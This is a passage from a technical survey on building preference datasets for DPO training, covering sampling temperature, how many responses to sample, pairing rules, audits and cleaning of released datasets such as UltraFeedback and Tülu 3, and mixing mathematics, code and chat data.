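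In the other experiment, from *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B over several rounds, sampling new responses from the latest version each time. At temperatures above 1, lowering the temperature improved the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score. At much lower temperatures the score fell again, which they put down to a lack of variety.

They explain the first effect through hard negatives, a term from search engines for wrong results that look right. In a separate test on school mathematics, the chosen response was always correct and only the rejected one changed. From worst to best, the rejected responses were an unrelated text, an answer to a similar question, a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, and a wrong answer sampled at a more suitable temperature. A plausible mistake, such as the eclipse explanation, is evidently more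 useful as a rejected response than gibberish.

An intermediate temperature worked best in both experiments, around 0.7 for Gemma with borrowed first tokens and apparently closer to 1 for Mistral. Neither experiment varied top-p. Starting at 0.7 or 0.8 is common practice, but the evidence for it is not strong.

Many more studies vary the temperature at test time, when a finished model responds to prompts. Rafailov and colleagues found that their DPO model did best on summarization at temperature 0. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a model that continued Shakespeare's sonnets did best at about 1.5 and worst at 0.5, the lowest temperature tried. It used a top-p of 0.9 to remove the most unlikely tokens.

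Such results don't apply to data generation, since a preference dataset needs two responses that differ in a useful way rather than the one good answer a user wants. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a temperature of 0.7 to generate training data and 0.25 for testing.

### How many responses to sample

More samples make the best response better and the worst one worse. Suppose the scores of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two scores is then also normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and its average size is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13\sigma$. For larger numbers, one has to compute the expected gap between best and worst numerically:

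| Responses | Expected gap in standard deviations | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 10 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 28 |
| 64 | 4.7 | 2,016 |
| 400 | 5.9 | 79,800 |

Going from two responses to four nearly doubles the gap between the best and worst scores, but going from four to eight adds only 38%. The gap in points also depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the model's scores. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the best and worst of four Moon responses will typically be about one point apart, which is less than the two or three points that He and colleagues recommend. To widen the gap, the builder can sample more responses or raise the temperature.

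Part of any gap between the best and worst scores is judging error. If the judge's errors vary as much as the responses' true quality, error accounts for half of the expected gap, regardless of the number of responses.

The usual rule of pairing the best response with the worst works less well when there are many samples per prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* tested this with UltraFeedback prompts and the ArmoRM reward model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-adjusted score of 23.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Training on best-over-worst pairs raised the score to 31.9 with two samples, 45.2 with five and 46.9 with 20, but the score was lower with 60 samples (43.0) and 400 samples (42.0).

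To find out which response caused the problem, the researchers sampled 400 responses per prompt and built pairs from different points in the score distribution, whose mean is $\mu$.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| best | worst | 42.0 |
| best | near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1 |
| best | near $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3 |
| best | near $\mu$ | 48.2 |
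| best | near $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3 |
| best | near $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4 |
| near $\mu + 2\sigma$ | near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 50.7 |

In the table, rejecting an average response worked almost as well as rejecting one near $\mu - 2\sigma$, although *Finding the Sweet Spot* concludes that the latter is crucial. The important thing seems to be that the rejected response is neither the very worst nor nearly as good as the chosen one.

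The paper argues that the very worst response is so harmful because the gap becomes large enough to flatten the DPO loss, and the model overfits. But this argument puts the reward model's scores into the loss where the trained model's own log-probability ratios belong, so it is at best an analogy. Another possible explanation is that the worst of 400 responses is often broken in an unusual way, such as endless repetition, and so is too easy to tell from a good one. Yu and colleagues' test of a less extreme rejected response only partly fits these explanations, since it helped on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval 2.

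For practical use, *Finding the Sweet Spot* proposes taking the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. The worst of five averages about $\mu - 1.16\sigma$, so it approximates $\mu - 2\sigma$ poorly, but according to the table's figures this hardly matters. With this rule, scores rose for all four models as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, except for a small drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

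The improvement requires far more sampling, though. Five samples for each of the 61,100 training prompts in the binarized UltraFeedback make about 305,000 responses, and 400 make over 24 million. With 400 samples per prompt, the best-over-$\mu - 2\sigma$ pairs gave a score of 49.1 on AlpacaEval 2, while Meng and colleagues had reported 48.2 for the same model with DPO and only five samples. On school mathematics, the proposed rule gave 76.9 with five samples and 77.3 with 200.

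Using a better ranking model may improve results with fewer resources than sampling more responses. Meng and colleagues' score of 48.2 probably comes from data that ArmoRM ranked, since they scored 40.3 with PairRM and report much better results with ArmoRM. If nothing else changed, replacing the ranker added about eight points without any extra responses.

Other studies also found diminishing returns. In *InCo-DPO*, performance levelled off at about five samples, and two samples with borrowed first tokens did as well as five without. Jin and colleagues saw smaller and smaller gains as they lengthened the lists of responses. They also kept the responses from earlier training rounds, which raised a Gemma 2 model's length-adjusted score from 55.1 to 56.0 without extra sampling.

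When the samples come from many models, judging them can cost more than generating them. *TaP* has 65 responses per prompt, which allow 2,080 pairwise comparisons. To avoid judging them all, it sorts the responses to each prompt into five clusters of similar texts and keeps one from each, usually the most typical. It always keeps GPT-4's response, to guarantee at least one good answer. The judge sees varied responses while judging only five, but GPT-4 appears in every set of five, so if it nearly always wins, its style will predict the label.

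## Audits of released datasets and the mixing of mathematics, code and chat

Anyone can rescore the pairs in a released dataset, even if its builders never published their decoding settings. Djuhera and colleagues rescored five datasets and then trained eight models on each of them:

- The Tülu 3 8B mix, with 272,898 pairs by their count.
- UltraFeedback, with pairs for just over 60,000 prompts.
- The ORPO mix, 44,218 pairs that Maxime Labonne gathered from other open datasets. (It shares its name with a training algorithm.)
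- HelpSteer2, with 10,681 prompts and responses that people had rated.
- Code-Preference-Pairs, with about 55,000 pairs in which one program works and the other contains a deliberately inserted bug.

### When a label and a reward model disagree

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct classified each prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and the reward model FsfairX scored both responses. In four of the datasets, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a bug is easier to spot than a slightly weaker explanation.

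That doesn't mean that 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. Suppose the labels and the reward model are each right in 85% of pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in about 72% of pairs and both are wrong in about 2%, so they agree in roughly 75%. Very different error rates can produce almost the same agreement:

| Labels that are right | Reward model is right | Agreement | Disagreements in which the label is wrong |
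|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 74% | 15% |
| 85% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| 77% | 95% | 74% | 85% |

Agreement between the judge and the reward model doesn't prove that a label is right. If both favour long answers, they will choose the longer answer in some pairs where the shorter one was better.

FsfairX is also less independent than Djuhera and colleagues suggest, because its developers trained it partly on UltraFeedback. That training should have raised its agreement with the UltraFeedback labels, so the low agreement suggests that many of those pairs contain responses of similar quality. As a check, the researchers scored the Tülu 3 and ORPO pairs with a second reward model, Skywork. The score differences had a similar distribution, but that doesn't show that the two models disagree with the labels on the same pairs.

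Some pairs may have no correct label. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. When the researchers' own annotators disagreed about a pair, it was usually because they had different thresholds for the same criterion (37%), applied different criteria (29%) or were judging a subjective question with too little context (28%). For example, one annotator might prefer a direct answer and another a follow-up question.

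In other pairs, the annotators agreed that both responses were bad, often because both gave harmful advice (39%) or both were false or irrelevant (36%). The crowdworkers had to pick one anyway because they could not reject both.

Even a label that looks clearly wrong can be debatable. In one example, a user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The chosen response keeps talking about board games, and the rejected one suggests other activities. Yeh and colleagues count the label as an error, but the user may have meant other board games.

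### Better prompts and higher scores

In four of the datasets, more than 75% of the prompts were rated "good" or "excellent". HelpSteer2 was the exception, with 35% of its prompts rated "average" or worse. In most datasets, the better the prompt, the higher FsfairX scored the chosen response. Djuhera and colleagues take this as evidence that poorly written prompts may lead to worse training.

That is plausible, since a vague prompt gives a model little information. But FsfairX learned only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so its training does not make scores comparable across prompts. Rejected responses also scored higher as prompt quality rose, and both chosen and rejected responses scored higher on more difficult prompts, so the trend may partly reflect which kinds of prompt this reward model scores highly.

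### Removing suspicious pairs or flipping their labels

A builder who suspects that a label is wrong can remove the pair or flip the label. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. For each cleaned dataset, they trained Llama-3-8B with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO on the pairs. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained models' responses.

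The method that did best on this measure used six public reward models to compare the responses in every pair. If more than half ranked the rejected response higher, the researchers treated the label as unreliable.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority objects, remove the pair | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
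| Majority objects, flip the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six object, remove the pair | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o objects, remove the pair | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing pairs generally worked better than flipping labels. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels differed from the majority vote. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Flipping the label doesn't make such a pair more useful.

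GPT-4o as a single judge also handled some pairs worse than the committee of six reward models. When both responses are harmful, GPT-4o still has to choose one, so about half the time it confirms the existing label and the pair stays in the dataset. The six reward models tend to disagree on such a pair, which makes removal more likely.

The table's results for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, are hard to explain. Removing the pairs whose labels all six models disagreed with cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27. Removing the pairs whose labels a majority disagreed with, a larger group that includes all of the first, raised it to 8.48. Scores probably vary a lot between training runs, which would make small differences in the table unreliable.

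The measure may also favour the committee, because reward models tend to share biases. For 200 test prompts, Yeh and Li had GPT-4o compare responses from models trained on cleaned data with responses from models trained on the original data. In these comparisons, majority removal came first only on HelpSteer2. On Anthropic-HH, it won or tied 70.5% of the time, while a method that keeps only the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags reached 76%. That method discards about 96% of the dataset and ignores the responses and labels, so better labels are not the only possible reason for the improvements.

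Cleaning can also do harm. On UltraFeedback, only three of the 13 methods gave a higher reward score than no cleaning. Nobody knows the true labels, so the benchmark can't measure how many of the removed labels were wrong. Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, which is a particular concern for pairs where people disagree because they want different things.

Djuhera and colleagues tried a simpler filter that keeps a pair only if FsfairX agrees with its label. They applied it to each of the five datasets and trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each filtered dataset. All ten averages rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On the single-turn part of HelpSteer3, the filter added 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen.

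They also tested a filter that keeps only pairs with large reward gaps, which lowered the HelpSteer3 averages by 1.1 and 0.7 points. They call this filter "RIP-style", but RIP keeps pairs with small gaps. The result, like that of He and colleagues, is therefore evidence against selecting for large gaps, not against RIP.

### What the five datasets do to a model

For the main comparison, Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with SFT on the Tülu 3 data and then with DPO on each dataset. The table gives the averages over 14 benchmarks and some of the Llama scores. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs, and ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions. The numbers of mathematics pairs are estimates based on each dataset's size and its share of mathematics prompts.

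| Preference data | Mathematics pairs | Llama average | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.09 | 57.93 | 54.95 | 76.19 | 12.08 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 8B mix | 45,600 | 53.96 | 67.24 | 57.93 | 79.48 | 22.66 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mix | 12,800 | 52.09 | 64.63 | 56.91 | 81.96 | 20.39 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,200 | 51.39 | 61.59 | 56.91 | 78.47 | 18.81 | 58.39 |
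| HelpSteer2 | 350 | 50.44 | 59.15 | 54.52 | 76.88 | 14.88 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0 | 50.16 | 70.68 | 45.05 | 76.35 | 15.11 | 58.11 |

The Tülu 3 data gave the best average for both models and for the six others in the study, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters. The order of the next two datasets, UltraFeedback and ORPO, is less certain because their averages for those six models are swapped between the paper's summary table and its detailed tables. For SmolLM-3-3B, the two averages differ by almost four points.

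Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's HumanEval score by almost 13 points but lowered its ARC-Challenge score by almost 10. Training only on code doesn't always lower ARC-Challenge scores this much. Qwen's stayed about the same (59.22 before, 59.56 after), while its HumanEval score rose from 72.66 to 84.54. HumanEval scores rose for all eight models, and ARC-Challenge scores fell for six.

The paired programs in Code-Preference-Pairs differ in their comments as well as their correctness. The working version comes with inline explanations, and in some pairs the two programs do the same thing and only the comments differ. Comments therefore predict the label, just as bullet points can in a chat dataset. This may explain some of the harm to other skills, but it doesn't invalidate the HumanEval gain, since that benchmark runs the programs.

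The number of mathematics pairs only partly explains performance on mathematics benchmarks. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the absolute number matters more than the share, because the ORPO mix has a larger share of mathematics than the Tülu 3 data but does worse on mathematics benchmarks. It did do worse on MATH, but on GSM8K it beat the Tülu 3 data for both Llama and Qwen with fewer than a third as many mathematics pairs. UltraFeedback, with only about 2,200 mathematics pairs, raised MATH scores by more than 60% as much as the Tülu 3 data did, and even the code-only data raised them by three points.

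The comparison also favours the largest dataset because models trained on it receive more updates. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen for one pass over each dataset in batches of 128, which gives about 2,130 updates for the Tülu 3 data, 345 for the ORPO mix and 83 for HelpSteer2. A small dataset might have done better with more passes or a higher learning rate, but the researchers held both constant.

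None of the 14 benchmarks uses ratings of open-ended chat from people or a judge. HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback might therefore have improved the models in ways the average doesn't measure. The study also can't show how much a larger share of mathematics or code harms conversational ability.

### UltraMix in three versions

Djuhera and colleagues used their annotations to build a new dataset, UltraMix, out of the five existing ones. For the first version, they kept pairs that met these conditions:

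- The prompt was "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy".
- FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one.
- The chosen response's score was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or above the 80th percentile for Code-Preference-Pairs.

They also removed duplicate prompts, because the Tülu 3 mix overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback. About 170,000 pairs remained. Llama averaged 54.16 with this version, only slightly above the 53.96 with the Tülu 3 data, and several important scores fell. HumanEval dropped from 67.24 to 65.61, MATH from 22.66 to 21.22 and IFEval from 80.35 to 79.38.

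The researchers then added 17,000 pairs to restore mathematics and code, bringing the total to 187,000. Finally, to improve instruction following, they relaxed the quality condition and added 3,000 pairs with information-seeking or reasoning prompts. The table shows roughly how many pairs of each kind are in each version, based on the shares in the paper's appendix.

| | Tülu 3 8B mix | UltraMix-170k | UltraMix-187k | UltraMix-190k |
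|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 105,000 | 53,000 | 59,000 | 62,000 |
| Reasoning | 25,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 14,000 |
| Mathematics | 46,000 | 32,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Code | 34,000 | 37,000 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| Llama average | 53.96 | 54.16 | 55.36 | 56.04 |
| Qwen average | 59.56 | 60.48 | 61.62 | 62.05 |

Compared with the Tülu 3 mix, the first version has about half as many information-seeking pairs and 60% fewer reasoning pairs. This may be a side effect of the cut-off on reward scores. The researchers set one cut-off per dataset. If FsfairX scores typical reasoning answers lower than typical code answers, a single cut-off will remove more of the reasoning pairs. A separate cut-off for each domain would avoid this.

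The first version contains more code pairs than the Tülu 3 mix, yet both models did worse on HumanEval. A lack of code pairs can't explain this, so which code pairs were kept, or the other data in the mix, must have mattered.

The paper isn't consistent about the shares. Mathematics makes up 17% of the Tülu 3 data according to the main text and 16.7% according to the appendix, but 5.3% according to a table. The information-seeking share also suggests that the appendix is more reliable than the table. The last step added only 3,000 pairs, so it can't have raised that share by more than about 1.6 percentage points. The share rises from 33.4% to 38.7% in the table, but from 31.8% to 32.7% in the appendix.

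If the mathematics share started at 5.3%, the first round of filtering would have raised it almost fivefold, to 24.8%. By the appendix's numbers, it rose only from 16.7% to 18.6%.

The paper is also unclear about what the second step added. The main text describes the 17,000 extra pairs as mathematics and code, but the appendix describes them as high-scoring pairs from all five datasets. The counts fit the appendix better, because mathematics and code account for only about 7,000 of the increase. The gain of more than a point for each model therefore can't be credited to those two domains.

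The last step is also confounded. Between the second and third versions, UltraFeedback's share of the pairs fell from 9.2% (about 17,000 pairs) to 4.4% (about 8,000), while the number from the Tülu 3 mix rose by nearly 12,000. Perhaps the removal of duplicates kept different copies of the same prompts. Far more than 3,000 pairs changed, so the further gain of 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen may not come from the added instruction-following data.

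The final version beat the Tülu 3 data by 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen, with 30% fewer pairs, but the researchers had revised their recipe after seeing how these two models did on the same benchmarks. For the six other models, the gain was 1.1 to 1.9 points. This is better evidence that the dataset is good, although the same benchmarks had guided the revisions.

A much simpler method achieves part of the improvement. Keeping only the Tülu 3 pairs on which FsfairX agrees with the label, with no added data, gave averages of 54.94 for Llama and 60.48 for Qwen. This beats UltraMix-170k for Llama and matches it for Qwen. The final UltraMix scores higher than this filtered dataset by 1.1 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen.

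Djuhera and colleagues also built versions of UltraMix with some of the steps left out:

| Data | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B mix, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix with only the check on label order | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| UltraMix with only the filter for prompt quality | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix without the reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Full UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

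They conclude that the steps work only when combined. The second row is puzzling, though, because the same check on label order had improved each of the five datasets separately. Too many code pairs could explain some of the low scores, but not the drop in HumanEval scores (to 59.05 for Llama).

### Checking answers, running code and judging chat

Mixing domains also means using different ways to decide which response is better. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can extract each response's final answer and compare it with the reference, treating "1/2" and "0.5" as equal. For code, it can run each response against tests. Most chat prompts have no such check, so a person, a judge or a reward model has to compare the responses.

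A check avoids a judge's preference for length and formatting, but it creates a problem of its own. A pair needs one right and one wrong response, and good generators don't make enough mistakes. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples include both a right and a wrong answer is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With a success rate of 90% and four samples, the chance that a prompt yields a pair is 1 − 0.6561 − 0.0001, or about 34%. The other two thirds of prompts yield no pair, nearly always because all four answers are right. At a success rate of 99%, only 4% of prompts yield a pair.

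Dropping prompts that don't yield a preference pair can unintentionally change the domain mix. Suppose a builder starts with 50,000 mathematics prompts and 50,000 chat prompts, and samples four responses to each. A judge can nearly always pick a winner among the chat responses, so almost every chat prompt yields a pair. A mathematics prompt yields a pair only if it gets both correct and incorrect responses. If each response independently has a 90% chance of being correct, only about 17,000 mathematics prompts yield pairs, and mathematics makes up about a quarter of the dataset instead of the intended half.

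Sampling more responses produces pairs for more prompts. In this example, 57% of the prompts yield a pair with eight samples and 81% with 16. Harder problems also help, since at a success rate of 50%, four samples are enough for 88% of prompts. The builder could also add a weaker model to supply wrong answers, but if most of the wrong answers come from it, the trained model can learn to recognize the weaker model's style instead of checking the mathematics.

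Checks can also be wrong. A response can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a correct answer in an unexpected format may be marked wrong. Tests for code may be too weak to catch a bug. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with many more tests, and Llama's score before preference training was 57.93 on HumanEval but 43.29 on HumanEval+. By that measure, about a quarter of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong, and a dataset builder who relied on those tests would have labelled them correct.

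Checking correctness doesn't show which of two correct responses is better. If three of four solutions are right, the dataset builder needs another way to pick the chosen response. Always taking the longest or most neatly formatted one would bring back the bias the check was meant to avoid. Picking at random among the correct solutions is safer, although it doesn't reward clear explanations.

Checking pairs may not be worth the effort, since unchecked pairs from two small models worked about as well as checked ones in the mathematics experiment from *Decomposing the Delta*. Checking may be more useful for code, because a single wrong character can break a program that looks fine to a judge.

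### Choosing the domain shares

Comparisons of whole datasets can't show which proportions of mathematics, code and chat work best. The Tülu 3 data and Code-Preference-Pairs differ in domain, but also in size, prompts, generators and labeling method. UltraMix changed both the proportions and the quality of the pairs at the same time.

Datasets also differ in how much the two responses in each pair contrast. *Olmo 3* reports that replacing the generators of the OLMo 2 preference data with better models brought no gain, and that only building pairs with a larger contrast improved on that data. If one dataset has both more code and more contrast than another, comparing them can't show which difference helped.

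A mixed dataset doesn't improve all domains equally. When Curci and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on the judged OLMo 2 mix, its IFEval score rose by 12.1 points and its HumanEval score by 6.7, but its GSM8K score rose by only 0.9. Qwen2-1.5B gained 9.2 points on IFEval, 3.6 on GSM8K and nothing on MATH-500. For both models, IFEval accounts for more than 40% of the total gain over seven benchmarks, so the average gain can hide how little a mix improves mathematics.

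Instead of changing the number of pairs, a developer can change how much each pair counts. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which each domain $i$ has its own dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ and a weight $\alpha_i$, and training minimizes the weighted sum of the DPO losses:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in \mathcal{D}_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_c, y_r)$$

If every pair has equal weight, the largest dataset dominates. With 90,000 chat pairs and 10,000 code pairs, code supplies only 10% of the terms in the sum. Setting $\alpha_i = 1/|\mathcal{D}_i|$ gives each domain the same total weight. Each code pair then counts nine times as much as each chat pair, which also amplifies any wrong labels or stylistic quirks in the code data.

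Neither setting is likely to be best for every skill, so developers often have to train many models to find a good mix. *AutoMixAlign* proposes adapting the mix to balance performance across tasks, which could reduce the number of models they need to train.

Adding preference pairs from a domain doesn't always raise low scores in that domain. In the Tülu 3 experiments, persona prompts for mathematics and code didn't improve the benchmarks they targeted. Code-Preference-Pairs did raise HumanEval scores for all eight models. UltraFeedback produced a large gain on MATH even though it contains very little mathematics.

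A direct test of domain shares would replace some pairs in a mixed dataset with pairs from one domain, without changing the total number of pairs or how each domain's responses are generated and ranked. The new shares would then be the likely cause of any change in scores.

The best total amount of data also depends on the domain. The *Olmo 3* developers trained on increasing numbers of pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, and performance peaked at different amounts for different kinds of task. If code peaks early and chat late, for instance, no single amount of data will be best for both. Enlarging the dataset to improve chat may then lower code scores, even if the share of code stays the same.
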